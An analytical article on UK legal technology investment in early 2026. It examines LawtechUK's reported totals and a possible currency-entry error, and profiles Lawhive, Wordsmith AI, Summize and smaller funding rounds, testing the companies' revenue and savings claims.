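Exchange rates cannot explain the difference. The three rounds were worth $190m, or about £142m at the rate of $1.335 to the pound that Law360 used in October. To get £156m, LawtechUK would have needed a rate of about $1.22, but the press figures were based on a rate of around $1.36.

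One of the companies may have raised more than it announced. Wordsmith AI probably didn't, because it is Scottish and its round was about £52m, which matches Scotland's 23% share of the £227m. That leaves Orbital and Lawhive. Orbital's announcements mention no further investment, and the podcast still gave its round as $60m in April, but either company could still have received an undisclosed investment.

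Another possibility is that LawtechUK entered one of the two $60m rounds as £60m:

| | As reported | With one $60m round entered as £60m |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital and Lawhive together | £88m | £104m |
| Wordsmith AI | £52m | £52m |
| Total | £140m | £156m |

This matches LawtechUK's total to the nearest million. If the round was Orbital's, it would account for almost all of the "over £60m" in conveyancing and real estate. But a £60m entry for Lawhive would fit just as well in the consumer category, which raised about £64m. The total cannot include both, since it would then be £172m.

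A currency error is the simplest explanation, though the match could be a coincidence and LawtechUK has not published its figures for each company. If LawtechUK made this mistake, the correct total for the half-year is about £211m. That is 12% more than its total for 2025, rather than 20%, and still higher than any other half-year it has published.

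## Lawhive: a consumer law firm run on its own AI system

Lawhive, a London company that does legal work for individuals and small businesses, announced a $60m (about £44m) Series B on 5 February 2026. Unlike Orbital, which sells software to law firms, Lawhive owns law firms. Its work includes divorces, disputes with landlords and house purchases.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm* that Mitch Rales, co-founder of the American industrial group Danaher, led the Series B. TQ Ventures, GV (formerly Google Ventures), Balderton Capital and Jigsaw also invested. All four had backed the $40m Series A in December 2024, as had the footballers Harry Maguire and Reece James, according to Global Legal Post's *UK New Law start-up Lawhive secures fresh funding for US expansion*. The Series B took the total raised to more than $115m.

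### Revenue and size

Lawhive put its revenue at more than $35m when it announced the round, seven times as much as a year before. The company's press release, in LawFuel's *LawHive Raises $60M to Expand US Legal Market Efforts*, calls this "annualized" revenue, which normally means the latest month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Because Lawhive was growing so fast, its actual revenue in the 12 months before the announcement would have been much lower, about $16m if it grew at a steady rate.

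The $35m probably includes the lawyers' share of the fees too, because law firms normally count everything clients pay for legal work as revenue. Most of Lawhive's lawyers are consultants, who are self-employed, work under a firm's licence and split their fees with it. Consultants generally keep around 70%, according to the Law Gazette. On that split, about $10.5m of the $35m would stay with Lawhive.

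Pierre Proner, the chief executive, told Kahn that the company aimed to grow another five- to sevenfold in 2026. At the slower rate, revenue would have nearly doubled by July, but Lawhive's website for law firm owners still gave it as $35m that month. The page may have been out of date.

Kahn puts the number of Lawhive's lawyers at about 500, and Legal Futures puts it at more than 450. In March 2026 Lawhive said it worked with more than 150 lawyers in the United States and was adding roughly one a day. That leaves perhaps 350 in the UK, about as many as in September 2025, when Proner expected 400 to 500 by the end of the year. Nearly all the recent growth therefore seems to have been in the United States.

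Lawhive reached its UK number partly by buying Woodstock Legal Services, a firm in Poole with about 50 consultants. Woodstock kept its name and chief executive, according to Legal Futures' *Acquisition and US ABS first for Lawhive after footballers invest*. Lawhive now advertises that Woodstock's revenue grew 3.5 times in 18 months with the same team, and calls this "the Lawhive effect". But Lawhive bought the firm in September 2025, less than 18 months ago, so some of that growth must have come before the purchase.

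### Why it stopped selling software

Proner and two colleagues had the idea for Lawhive after an airline cancelled their flights during the pandemic and refused a refund, according to GV's *Pierre Proner*. They first tried to sell automation software to small law firms. Many of the firms were reluctant, Proner told Kahn, partly because their lawyers feared that spending less time on a case would make the fee harder to justify. This was true even of firms that already charged fixed fees.

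Lawhive therefore became a law firm. Because it supplies both the software and the legal service, it can keep the savings, pass them to clients or share them with its lawyers. Proner says administrative work, such as invoicing and taking on new clients, accounts for up to 70% of a small firm's costs, which suggests that much of the saving comes from office work rather than legal drafting.

The disadvantage is that a law firm costs more to expand than a software company, which can add a customer for very little. Each new Lawhive case needs a lawyer, insurance and compliance checks, so a dollar of Lawhive's revenue is worth less to an investor than a dollar of Orbital's.

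Proner also says that lawyers on the platform earn up to 2.8 times what they would at a traditional practice, because they can handle far more cases. Some of that increase may come from their larger share of fees rather than from AI. By an old rule of thumb, an employed solicitor's salary is about a third of the fees they bring in, so moving to a 70% share would roughly double their income on the same fees.

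### One divorce, from enquiry to final order

Suppose a married couple in England have agreed to divorce and settled how to divide their money. One of them fills in the form on Lawhive's website.

The enquiry goes to Lawhive Ltd, a technology company that gives no legal advice. Lawhive offers a fixed fee, and its lawyers receive new cases as "pre-paid instructions", according to Lawhive's recruitment page *Practise the way you want*. In this example, the lawyer who takes the case works for Lawhive Legal Ltd, a separate company that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates.

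Lawhive then checks the client's identity, runs anti-money-laundering checks and opens a file. Its software drafts the divorce application. Proner told Kahn that the technology has "almost full autonomy" in uncontested divorces, with a lawyer reviewing the documents. The software also flags points where it is uncertain.

Once the lawyer has approved the application and sent it to the court, software can do little to speed up the divorce. The law requires a 20-week wait before the applicant can ask for a conditional order, and another six weeks before the final order that ends the marriage. In the meantime, Lawhive can send letters and handle the paperwork. It pays the lawyer on the same day the lawyer bills the client.

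In a disagreement over the house or a pension, the lawyer would have to advise on a fair split, negotiate and perhaps go to court. Proner says the AI plays "a more supportive role" in complex disputes.

**The fee.** Lawhive advertises a "market-leading fee share" in Lawhive's *Consultant Solicitor* (2026), a job advert, but gives no percentage. Legal Futures describes the charge from the other side, as a monthly platform fee that rises with the amount a lawyer bills. An example gives a sense of the sums. Machins' *Fixed Fee* lists £650 plus VAT for an uncontested divorce at a conventional firm. A firm that charged 30% less and gave the lawyer 70% would divide the money like this:

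| | Amount before VAT |
|---|---|
| Client pays | £455 |
| Lawyer keeps | about £319 |
| Firm keeps | about £136 |

Out of its £136, the firm has to pay for insurance, support staff, software and the advertising that brought in the client.

**Liability.** If the application contains a mistake, the client's claim is against Lawhive Legal, even if the AI wrote the part that is wrong. The firm has £3m of professional indemnity insurance, the minimum the SRA sets for law firms run as companies. Some lawyers on the platform work for other small firms, which are liable instead, so clients should check which firm they are hiring.

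Lawhive has a stronger reason than Orbital to find its software's mistakes, because its own firm is responsible for them. But like Orbital, it gives no error rate in its public claims. Its AI assistant, Lawrence, passed the Solicitors Qualifying Examination in about 2023, but an exam result does not show how often the software gets real cases wrong.

### Alternative business structures

Lawhive's investors can own a law firm because of the Legal Services Act 2007. Before the Act, only lawyers could own solicitors' firms in England and Wales. The Act created the alternative business structure, a licensed law firm that non-lawyers may own or manage. The regulator has to approve outside owners with a stake of 10% or more, and the firm must appoint one person responsible for its legal practice and one for its finances. Lawhive received the SRA's approval in 2023, according to Legaltech Hub's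 *The Law Firm Rebooted*.

Other investors have used the same freedom to buy consumer law firms that LawtechUK's figures don't cover. The investment company Investcorp backs Stowe Family Law, for example, and the law firm group Lawfront bought Field Seymour Parkes in April 2026, as the Law Gazette reports. No top-100 corporate law firm in the UK has accepted private equity since DWF did in 2023.

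Most American states still forbid outside ownership of law firms. Arizona has allowed it through alternative business structures since January 2021, under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2020-173* (2020). A committee reviews each application and the court makes the final decision, according to LawNext's *Arizona licenses first three alternative business structures for delivering legal services* (2021). Lawhive opened in the United States in June 2025, bought a small Arizona firm and became the first UK firm to own a licensed structure there.

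Lawhive uses that licence to support a business in 35 states and plans to reach all 50. It recruits American lawyers as "co-counsel", who share cases with its Arizona firm. It also wants to buy firms across the country, starting with those in fields such as family law and immigration. It says these firms will keep their "legal independence" while Lawhive takes over the infrastructure around them. In states that ban outside ownership, this could mean that lawyers still own the firm and Lawhive owns only the company that runs the firm's back office.

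The arrangement makes Lawhive depend heavily on one state's rules. In February 2026 the Arizona committee recommended requiring licensed firms to provide legal services themselves and to devote part of their business to people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona May Crack Down on Referral Law Firms* (2026). The committee was targeting firms that collect injury claims and refer them elsewhere. Lawhive could probably meet both conditions, but a stricter local requirement would be awkward for a company that uses Arizona as a base for serving the rest of the country.

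American clients also face different terms. Lawhive limits its liability for use of its US site and services to what the client paid in the previous 12 months, except where the law forbids this. The client's separate agreement with the law firm governs claims about the legal work.

### Why investors avoided consumer law

In 2021 Sako and Parnham found that only 3.2% of funding for UK legal tech start-ups went to those serving individuals and small businesses, although these made up 45% of the start-ups they could classify. That share of the $853m they counted is about $27m, so Lawhive's Series B alone was more than twice what all these start-ups had raised.

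The investors interviewed worried most about the cost of finding customers. People rarely divorce or write a will more than once or twice in their lives, so a consumer company has to keep paying for advertising to replace the clients it has served. A company that sells to law firms can collect subscriptions from the same customers for years. One investor estimated that building a popular consumer brand could take decades and cost hundreds of millions of pounds, if not billions.

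Founders had found ways to reduce the problem. One family law company was adding subscriptions for separated parents to its one-off services. Another made 66% of its revenue by selling further services to existing customers. The founder of a wills and probate business avoided the label and called it a financial technology company, because investors would value it five times as highly.

Lawhive instead recruits lawyers who already have clients. On its recruitment page, it offers them "up to 30% extra work" on top of their existing practice. A lawyer with 100 cases would get at most 30 more from Lawhive. The original 100, or 77% of the new total, would cost Lawhive nothing in consumer advertising. Buying firms such as Woodstock has the same effect, since the clients come with the lawyers.

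Lawhive's repeat customers are therefore lawyers, who pay it a share of every bill. This makes the business much easier to finance than a website that has to find every divorcing couple itself. It also means that many of Lawhive's clients would probably have found a lawyer without it.

### How much of the consumer share is Lawhive

Hilborne reports that consumer companies received 28% of the investment in early 2026, or £64m. If LawtechUK classes Lawhive as a consumer company, Lawhive's £44m is over two-thirds of that total. The other consumer companies then raised about £20m, which is 11% of what all companies except Lawhive raised. If LawtechUK mistakenly entered Lawhive's round as £60m, the others raised only about £4m.

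The reported consumer share for 2024, 8%, looks wrong. Lawhive's Series A in December 2024 was worth about £31m at the exchange rate of the time, but 8% of that year's £139.6m is only £11m. LawtechUK may have counted the round in 2025, when the money could have arrived. Moving it back to 2024 removes the steady rise in the reported shares:

| | Consumer share, as reported | With the Series A moved from 2025 to 2024 |
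|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8% | 25% |
| 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| First half of 2026 | 28% | 28% |

LawtechUK might instead have counted the round in 2024 under another category, or missed it. In either case, the true consumer share for 2024 would be between 25% and 30%, and there would still be no steady rise. The consumer share was probably just high whenever LawtechUK counted one of Lawhive's two large rounds. Investors have become willing to back Lawhive, but there is little sign yet that they have changed their minds about consumer law in general.

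### "Improve rather than replace"

LawtechUK concluded in October 2026 that investors prefer "technologies that improve existing legal workflows rather than replace them". Orbital and Wordsmith AI fit this description because they sell tools to lawyers who stay in their existing firms or departments. Together they raised about £96m, or 42% of the total.

Lawhive, with 19%, is a poor fit. Proner contrasts it with companies that design software around how lawyers already work, and told Kahn, "We're doing the opposite." Lawhive replaces much of how a small law firm operates, from the first enquiry to the final bill. Alecto, the conveyancing firm that Rose reported on in November, is trying the same approach.

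The claim is more accurate about lawyers than about workflows. In LawtechUK's previous Snapshot announcement, Beth Fellner of Legal Geek said the opportunity lay in supporting legal expertise, not replacing it. Lawhive has hundreds of lawyers, and Proner says it will "remain lawyer-led". None of the three biggest rounds went to a company that does without lawyers.

Even so, the distinction does not rule out job losses for lawyers. If software lets one lawyer do the work of two and the number of cases stays the same, half the lawyers have nothing to do. Whether that happens depends on how many new clients lower prices attract, which LawtechUK's categories cannot show.

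The funding figures also do not show what investors would back if they had a free choice. Few companies offer legal services without lawyers, partly because the law reserves some work for authorised providers. LawtechUK says there is a "clear distinction" between what founders build and what investors back. This would be good evidence of a preference, but LawtechUK's published findings do not include the numbers behind this claim.

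### Whether the money widens access to justice

Blacklaws of LawtechUK welcomed the growth in consumer investment because it could improve access to justice. About 3.6 million adults in England and Wales have an unmet legal need each year, Blacklaws wrote in the Law Society Gazette. Of the adults who had faced a legal problem in the previous four years, 38% received no help. Blacklaws describes many of these as cases that people "simply cannot afford to fight".

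Lower prices would help, and Lawhive says it is on average 30% cheaper than high-street firms. It also promises to beat any law firm's quote by at least 10%, and its *Find a solicitor in 5 minutes* advertises solicitors for "up to 50% of the cost" of a high-street firm. These are the company's own claims, and the saving depends on which firm is used for comparison. Taking 30% off Machins' fee gives £546 including VAT. Divorce-Online's *Fixed Fee Divorce Solicitors* offers a solicitor for £499 including VAT, so a 30% discount is not unusual among online services.

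The bigger problem is that the AI saves the most on cases that are already the cheapest. MoneyHelper's *How much does divorce or dissolution cost* says a divorcing couple's financial dispute can cost £30,000 plus VAT or more if it reaches a contested final hearing. A 30% reduction would still leave a bill of £21,000 plus VAT, which most people without a lawyer could not pay. These disputes also need the most human judgement, so the software can automate less of the work.

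Lawhive's cases only partly match the unmet need that Blacklaws describes, which is greatest in employment, housing, divorce and death. Lawhive handles divorces and landlord disputes, but also house purchases, where buyers normally hire a conveyancer anyway. Because most of the $60m is for the United States, any improvement it brings in access to justice will mainly benefit Americans. Proner says the unmet need there is worth a trillion dollars, but people who cannot afford a lawyer will become customers only if a firm can serve them at a price they can afford.

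The government's own examples are very different businesses. In a response to a parliamentary committee, reported by Rose on 4 December 2026, it named four companies that use AI to improve access to justice:

| Company | What it helps with | Regulated? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| amicable | Divorce | No, but it is setting up a regulated law firm | – |
| Valla | Employment disputes | No | Over 13,000 people |
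| Contend | Explaining rights and preparing documents | No | Over 150,000 people since 2024 |
| LawFairy | Immigration | Yes | First completed consumer case announced in November 2026 |

In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice. Sprintlaw is an unregulated provider, and its *Engagement Letter* (2026) lists the work it may not do: court representation, litigation, notary services, administering oaths, and preparing probate or conveyancing documents. Immigration advice also needs authorisation, under separate rules.

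Unregulated companies don't have a law firm's compliance and compulsory insurance costs, so they can afford to help people who would never pay £455. However, their clients cannot take a complaint to the Legal Ombudsman, and if bad advice loses them a claim, the company may have no insurance to pay them. Using one may still be worthwhile for somebody who would otherwise get no help, but less so for somebody who would have hired a solicitor instead.

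The user numbers Blacklaws gives in the Gazette suggest that Valla and Contend reach far more people than a law firm could at the same cost. But the figures do not show how many of those people won their case or recovered any money, and 150,000 people over more than a year is small compared with the 3.6 million who have an unmet need every year.

LawFairy offers cheap automated answers with the protection of regulation. Its software follows coded legal rules, and generative AI helps with the interface but does not decide the legal conclusions. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss national whose adviser had prepared a visa application in the wrong category. LawFairy's £149 assessment identified the correct category. For a separate fee, a solicitor found further problems, corrected the application and took it through to approval.

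## Wordsmith AI: software for companies' own lawyers

Wordsmith AI, an Edinburgh company that makes AI software for companies' own lawyers, announced a $70m (£52m) Series B on 3 June 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Wordsmith's US$70 Million Series B* (2026) names Highland Europe and Index Ventures as the round's leaders. The round was bigger than Orbital's or Lawhive's.

A spokesperson listed all of the company's rounds for Artificial Lawyer's *Wordsmith Celebrates $14m Series B Extension* (2026):

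| Date | Round | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Seed | $5m | Index Ventures |
| June 2025 | Series A | $25m | Index Ventures |
| June 2026 | Series B | $70m | Highland Europe and Index Ventures |
| August 2026 | Series B extension | $14m | Intact Private Capital |
| | **Total** | **$114m** | |

In an extension, investors add money to a round the company has already announced. This one was worth about £10m and came in the second half of the year, so the £227m doesn't include it. FT Ventures, the Financial Times' investment arm, also bought a stake, and the newspaper's lawyers use the software.

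Wordsmith was worth $100m at its Series A, according to Legal IT Insider's *Wordsmith AI Raises $25M Series A and hits $100m valuation*, but the company did not disclose a valuation in 2026. Series B investors often buy 10% to 20% of a company. By that rule of thumb, the $70m round would value Wordsmith at $350m to $700m.

Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Highland Europe, calls the company Wordsmith AI Inc., and "Inc." usually means an American corporation. Law360's *Wordsmith Raises $14M As It Expands AI For In-House Teams* calls it Wordsmith AI Ltd., the British form. If investors bought shares in an American parent company, LawtechUK would still count the money because Wordsmith started in Edinburgh, but Beauhurst might not.

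### Founders and US plans

Ross McNairn, the chief executive, was a lawyer who disliked recording work in six-minute blocks and left to become a software engineer. He later held senior product jobs at the travel companies Skyscanner and TravelPerk (now Perk). Volodymyr Giginiak, the chief technology officer, spent more than ten years at Facebook and Instagram and more than six at Microsoft. Robbie Falkenthal, the chief operating officer, came from KPMG and Perk, according to Highland Europe's *Wordsmith Raises $70m to Bring Legal Work Back In-House* (2026).

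Wordsmith had 130 employees in June and wanted about 300 by the end of 2026, as Legal IT Insider's *The front door that does the work* reports. Coverager's *Wordsmith raises $14 million led by Intact Private Capital* put the number at about 170 in August, based on LinkedIn. Wordsmith then had to add about 26 people a month to reach its target.

The company has offices in London and New York and is hiring in the United States, the UK and the rest of Europe. It plans to use the August funding to expand in North America and sell to banks and insurers. Wordsmith has not said how many of the new jobs will be in Scotland.

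### How a sales contract moves through the software

Alice, a salesperson, has a customer ready to buy £200,000 of her company's software. The customer wants to use its own contract, so Alice needs a lawyer to check it. Wordsmith demonstrates its product with a similar request, though the £200,000 figure here is invented.

Alice posts the contract in Slack, her company's messaging app. The software marks the request as high priority and gathers background from the sales database, Slack and the system that stores the company's contracts.

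It then compares the contract with the company's playbook, which sets out the terms its lawyers want, will accept and will refuse. Wordsmith says a review can include more than 100 checks. For example, the playbook might limit the company's liability to the £200,000 in fees the customer pays, while the customer's draft sets the limit at five times the fees, £1m. The software would flag the clause, show which rule it breaks and draft a replacement as a "redline", an edit that both sides can see.

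Sometimes the usual rules don't suit the deal. Dunnett's *Contextual Reviews* gives the example of a playbook that specifies payment within 30 days when the company has already agreed to 90. The lawyer can change the rules for one contract before the review starts, without altering the playbook. If Alice's company badly needs the sale this week, the lawyer might accept a liability limit of £400,000.

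The lawyer reads the redline and accepts or changes each edit. Alice gets the reviewed contract in Slack, and the customer gets it by email. If the customer sends back changes, the software checks only those changes. It files the final version with the company's other contracts.

Some of this was unfinished when Wordsmith raised the money. In *Wordsmith raises $70m to build the platform*, McNairn (2026) promised a single inbox for all requests by the end of June, an owner and deadline for every request by the end of September, and tracking of legal spending by the end of the year.

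The method works best for problems the lawyers foresaw. If the customer's contract claims rights over products Alice's company has not yet built, and no rule covers this, the software may not flag it. Wordsmith tells customers that "nothing gets missed" when it reviews data protection contracts, but gives no error rate to support this.

### When a lawyer has to approve

The legal team decides in advance how much the software may do alone. Wordsmith (2026) describes three settings:

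| Setting | Typical request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low touch | "What is our policy on gifts?" | The AI answers from documents the legal team has chosen |
| Medium touch | A standard confidentiality agreement | The software fills in an approved template |
| High touch | A sensitive contract | The AI drafts, and nothing goes out until a lawyer approves it |

Alice's contract needs the high-touch setting. At DataSnipper, another customer, the software gives employees a "green light" if a contract is acceptable and sends risky contracts to the lawyers. A wrong green light is dangerous because a salesperson is unlikely to question it. However, some employees would otherwise not consult a lawyer at all. In a survey that Wordsmith cites, 67% of respondents admitted to bypassing their legal department.

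Companies can begin by having lawyers approve every answer and relax the rules later, according to Slack. The software can also reuse an approved answer when someone asks a similar question. This saves time, but if the lawyer approved a mistake, the software may repeat it to everyone who asks.

### The models behind it

Wordsmith runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Wordsmith's *Enterprise-Grade Security for In-House Legal Teams*, all three have agreed not to store customers' data or train models on it. McNairn argues that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal work because of concerns about accuracy, sources and privacy. Wordsmith uses the same underlying models, so its advantage has to come from what it adds, mainly the playbooks, legal sources, approval steps and links to other software.

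It is less clear where the data is stored. Wordsmith's security page says Amazon's cloud service hosts it. *Wordsmith AI* (Delaney, 2026), an article on Microsoft's website, says the product is "built on Microsoft Azure", a competing cloud service. Wordsmith may use both, but a bank or insurer would want to know where its data would be held before signing up.

### Customers and revenue

Wordsmith says more than 500 companies use its software, including BT, Canva, Sage and Starling. It also says its revenue grew 14-fold in the year to June 2026, but it does not say what the revenue was. The company launched in January 2024, so it probably started from a low base.

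In its June 2025 press release, Wordsmith already claimed "hundreds" of in-house teams as customers. If that meant at least 200, the number of customers has grown about 2.5 times at most, so average revenue per customer must have risen more than fivefold. Perhaps many of the early customers were on trials or small contracts and have since bought full subscriptions. That would be a better sign for investors than many new customers.

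### Claimed savings

Every figure below comes from Wordsmith or McNairn:

| Customer | Work | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | Reviewing a software contract | 160 minutes, or 85% |
| Belron | Processing large batches | 238 minutes, or 70% |
| Preply | Answering repeat questions from sales staff | Up to 80% of the time |
| Remote | Sending requests to the right lawyer | The work of two full-time employees |
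| An unnamed company | Paying outside law firms | More than $10m in a year |

Wordsmith (2026) published the Belron figure when it announced that Belron would use the software, so the figure probably comes from a trial.

The 160-minute saving reported for Trustpilot cannot apply to every contract negotiation. If 160 minutes is 85% of the time a review used to take, a review took about 188 minutes and now takes 28. But Wordsmith's *Why Trustpilot stopped building legal AI in-house* says each lawyer was handling around 200 contract negotiations a month. At 188 minutes each, those would take 627 hours, nearly four times a normal working month, so most of them must have been much quicker than the reviews in the headline figure.

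Wordsmith also credits its software with helping Trustpilot respond to over 500 sales negotiation requests in the past year. One Trustpilot lawyer handles about that many negotiations in two and a half months. The 85% figure may be right for long software contracts, but it is weak evidence of how much the legal team's total workload has fallen.

### Why in-house teams buy it

A company loses nothing when its salaried lawyers finish sooner, unlike a law firm that bills by the hour. Many in-house teams are also overworked. In a survey by CLOC, an association for people who run legal departments, 53% of departments called contracts a growing strain, according to Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw's Business Model* (2026).

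In-house legal teams have adopted AI quickly. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), a survey of 300 American in-house professionals, found that 86% of teams use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. Everlaw sells legal software, so it has an interest in the result, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

Wordsmith mainly promises customers that they will spend less on outside law firms. In August, it said customers were saving seven-figure sums "in the first weeks of use". Savings reported that early are probably estimates based on future bills. Only companies that already spend many millions on law firms could save that much so quickly.

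McNairn's examples don't fully support the claim that every job done in-house means "one less invoice from a firm". They are confidentiality agreements, supplier reviews and privacy questionnaires, which many companies already handle themselves. Trustpilot's lawyers were doing their own contracts before they bought Wordsmith. Automating this work reduces what companies pay law firms only if their lawyers use the time they gain for work they would otherwise have sent out.

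Surveys show that in-house teams want to send less work to law firms. Law360 Pulse's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* reports that 64% expected to rely less on them. In December, Taylor (2026) reported a higher figure in *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work*. That figure comes from Axiom, which supplies companies with temporary lawyers, and includes teams that were only considering moving work.

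Fewer clients, 26%, expect to spend less on law firms, according to a survey by CLOC and the consultancy Harbor reported in Artificial Lawyer's *Some Clients See Law Firm Spend Drop Just As AI Embeds*. Rising fees explain part of the difference. If a law firm raises its hourly rates by 10%, a client has to buy about 9% fewer hours to keep its bill the same.

Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) found that 47% of legal chiefs were relying on outside providers to cope with extra work and risk, up from 32% a year earlier. This does not directly contradict the other surveys, because "outside providers" can include businesses other than law firms. It suggests that companies are using AI and outside help together because the work is growing faster than their teams.

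Association of Corporate Counsel's *Total Legal Spend by Company Revenue Hits Six-Year Low in 2026* (2026) offers some support for Wordsmith's case, since it measures spending rather than intentions. But legal spending can rise and still fall as a share of revenue if revenue grows faster. Most of Wordsmith's customers can more realistically hope for slower growth in law firms' bills than for a $10m cut.

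### Documents and contracts still raised more money

Wordsmith's main product fits LawtechUK's documents and contracts category. The shares that Hilborne reports for this category fell, but the amount of money rose:

| | Total investment | Documents and contracts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | £139.6m | 67% | about £94m |
| First half of 2026 | £227m | 47% | about £107m |

The category therefore raised 14% more in six months than in the whole of 2024. Its share fell because investment in other kinds of legal tech, including Orbital's and Lawhive's rounds, grew faster. LawtechUK first published a much lower share for 2024, and by that figure the category has grown more than fivefold.

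Assuming LawtechUK counted Wordsmith under documents and contracts, Wordsmith's £52m round was almost half of the category's money. The other companies raised about £55m. Without Wordsmith, the category would have received 31% of all investment rather than 47%.

The 47% may not be comparable with some older figures, because LawtechUK's earlier Snapshots also gave each category's share of deals, which counts funding rounds regardless of their size. A category can have a small share of the deals but a large share of the money. Wordsmith alone was one of the 17 companies that raised money in early 2026, or 6% of them, but it received 23% of the investment.

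## Summize and the smaller rounds

Summize, a Manchester company that makes contract software for in-house legal teams, announced a $50m (about £37m) investment on 27 January 2026. It was probably the fourth-largest round in LawtechUK's £227m total, although it does not appear in news coverage of the Snapshot. If so, the remaining 13 companies raised an average of £2.6m.

*Summize Raises $50 Million to Accelerate Global Expansion* (Chan, 2026) names four investors: existing shareholders Maven Capital Partners and YFM Equity Partners, and new investors Kennet Partners and Federated Hermes Private Equity. Summize (2026) calls the round a Series B, while BusinessCloud's *LegalTech* describes it as a £40m "funding and reinvestment round". "Reinvestment" may mean that some shareholders sold their shares and put part of the proceeds back in, in which case the company received less than $50m of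 new money.

Summize says its annual recurring revenue more than doubled in each of the past five years, which amounts to a more than 32-fold increase. It does not publish the revenue itself, so it could still be a small business. A 32-fold increase would turn £50,000 into £1.6m, or £500,000 into £16m. In the second half of 2025, annual recurring revenue was 97% higher than a year earlier, so growth may have slowed to just below doubling.

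Tom Dunlop, Summize's chief executive, says the company will spend the money on products and markets that already work. Earlier rounds paid for riskier steps, such as entering the United States, where the company now has offices in Boston and San Diego. Its customers include the financial company Revolut and the Miami Heat basketball team.

### Contracts inside Word, Outlook and Slack

Contract lifecycle management software handles a contract from the first request through drafting and signature to storage and renewal. It works only if people use it, and a sales manager who needs a contract twice a year may email a lawyer instead of logging in to a separate system. The company then has no complete record of what it has signed.

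Summize puts these steps inside programs that staff already use, including Word, Outlook, Microsoft Teams, Slack and the sales systems Salesforce and HubSpot. Suppose a company hires an events supplier for two years. A manager could request the contract in Slack, and a lawyer could edit it in Word and handle the supplier's changes from Outlook. If all of this is saved in one record, the company can check the notice period before the contract renews.

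Summize's product overlaps with Wordsmith AI's, which also takes requests through Slack and reviews contracts. Summize started with software that summarised contracts and later expanded to the rest of the contract process. A partner at YFM says customers get "an incredible ROI" (return on investment), but gives no figure for the time or money they save.

### Why the £227m probably includes Summize

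The North-West received 17% of the half-year's investment, or about £39m, and Summize's round accounts for £37m of that. If the regional total didn't include Summize, one or more other companies there must have raised nearly £39m. Tech.eu's *Legaltech funding in 2026* (2026) lists the ten largest European rounds of the year, and Summize is the only North-West company among them. The list is incomplete, since it omits Orbital, but a second round of that size in the region would be hard to miss.

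The documents and contracts category, which raised about £107m, also fits. Wordsmith AI's £52m, Summize's £37m and a £14m round for Avvoka, a London company that makes drafting software, add up to £103m.

LawtechUK's figure for later-stage investment, "over £160m", fits less well, because Summize and LawtechUK's three biggest companies raised £193m in total. LawtechUK may have put Summize's round in a different stage, as Tech.eu did by listing it under "Other". The regional and category figures are still good evidence that LawtechUK counted the round.

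### The other 13 companies

| Companies | Number | Money raised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI | 14 | £71m | £5.1m |
| Also without Summize | 13 | about £34m | £2.6m |
| Also without Avvoka | 12 | about £20m | £1.7m |

Company announcements and funding databases reveal five rounds that could belong to these 13 companies. LawtechUK has not confirmed any of them.

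| Company | Product | Amount | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avvoka | Document drafting for law firms | £14m | March |
| Antidote | Billing compliance for law firms | $5m (£3.7m) | January |
| Keith | Conveyancing firm built around AI | £2m | March |
| Crimson | AI tools for litigation | $2.5m (about £1.9m) | May |
| Karavel AI | AI software for legal services | £1.25m | January |

Avvoka turns a law firm's documents into templates. According to Tech.eu's *Avvoka secures £14M to expand AI drafting tools for law firms* (2026), a language model identifies the parts that change from one deal to the next, and built-in controls keep new drafts to the firm's standards. LegalReader's *Avvoka Announces £14m Investment Led by Mark O’Hare’s Valhalla Ventures* (2026) reports that the company is ten years old and had previously raised only £600,000, so it seems to have funded its growth mostly from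 customer revenue.

Antidote's round came a year after its first $2m, according to UKTN's *AI legal tech platform Antidote secures £4m seed round* (2026). The amounts for Keith and Karavel AI come from Nordic 9's *Keith Law raised £2 million in a seed funding round* (2026). Cameron reports in *Crimson raises $2.5m seed, opens New York office* (2026) that Crimson's revenue was growing by more than 30% a month. At that rate, revenue would multiply about 23 times in a year, which companies rarely sustain once they have more than a few customers.

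The five raised about £23m between them. That leaves £11m for the eight companies still unidentified, or £1.4m each.

BusinessCloud also lists a £15m investment in Chorus Intelligence under legal tech. Adding it would bring the identified rounds to £38m, more than the £34m available, so LawtechUK probably left it out. For the same reason, LawtechUK probably also left out a £15m round that BusinessCloud reports for a patent platform run by former employees of the data company Palantir.

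LawtechUK says funding for knowledge platforms "nearly quadrupled", but its published findings do not include the companies' names or an amount. None of the five companies in the table is an obvious candidate. Documents and contracts, conveyancing and real estate, and Lawhive together account for about £211m. If LawtechUK puts each company in one category and does not class Lawhive as a knowledge platform, that leaves at most £16m for all the other categories, including knowledge platforms. Their funding would then have risen from about £4m or less.

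One or two rounds could quadruple such a small total. Szaniszlo reports that knowledge management made up 15% of funded activity in the second half of 2025, or three of 20 companies. A likely example from 2025 is Let's Think, whose tool records senior lawyers' reasoning for their colleagues.

### Concentration in the first half of 2025

A few large rounds dominated the first half of 2025 too. Tech.eu's *Legaltech funding in H1 2025* (2026) puts UK investment at €132m, of which three companies raised €120m, or 91%. Luminance, which uses AI to analyse documents, raised €72m. Definely, whose software helps lawyers draft and check contracts, raised €26m, and Wordsmith AI raised €22m in its Series A.

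Those three rounds come to about £101m. Setting them against LawtechUK's totals gives this comparison:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest companies | about £101m (86%) | about £156m (69%) |
| Companies known to have raised over £10m | 3 | 5 |
| All other companies | 24 | 12 |
| Money the others shared | about £16m | about £20m |
| Average for the others | about £0.7m | about £1.7m |

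On these figures, the smaller companies raised more each in 2026 than a year before, but there were half as many of them. The top three's share of the money was, if anything, smaller.

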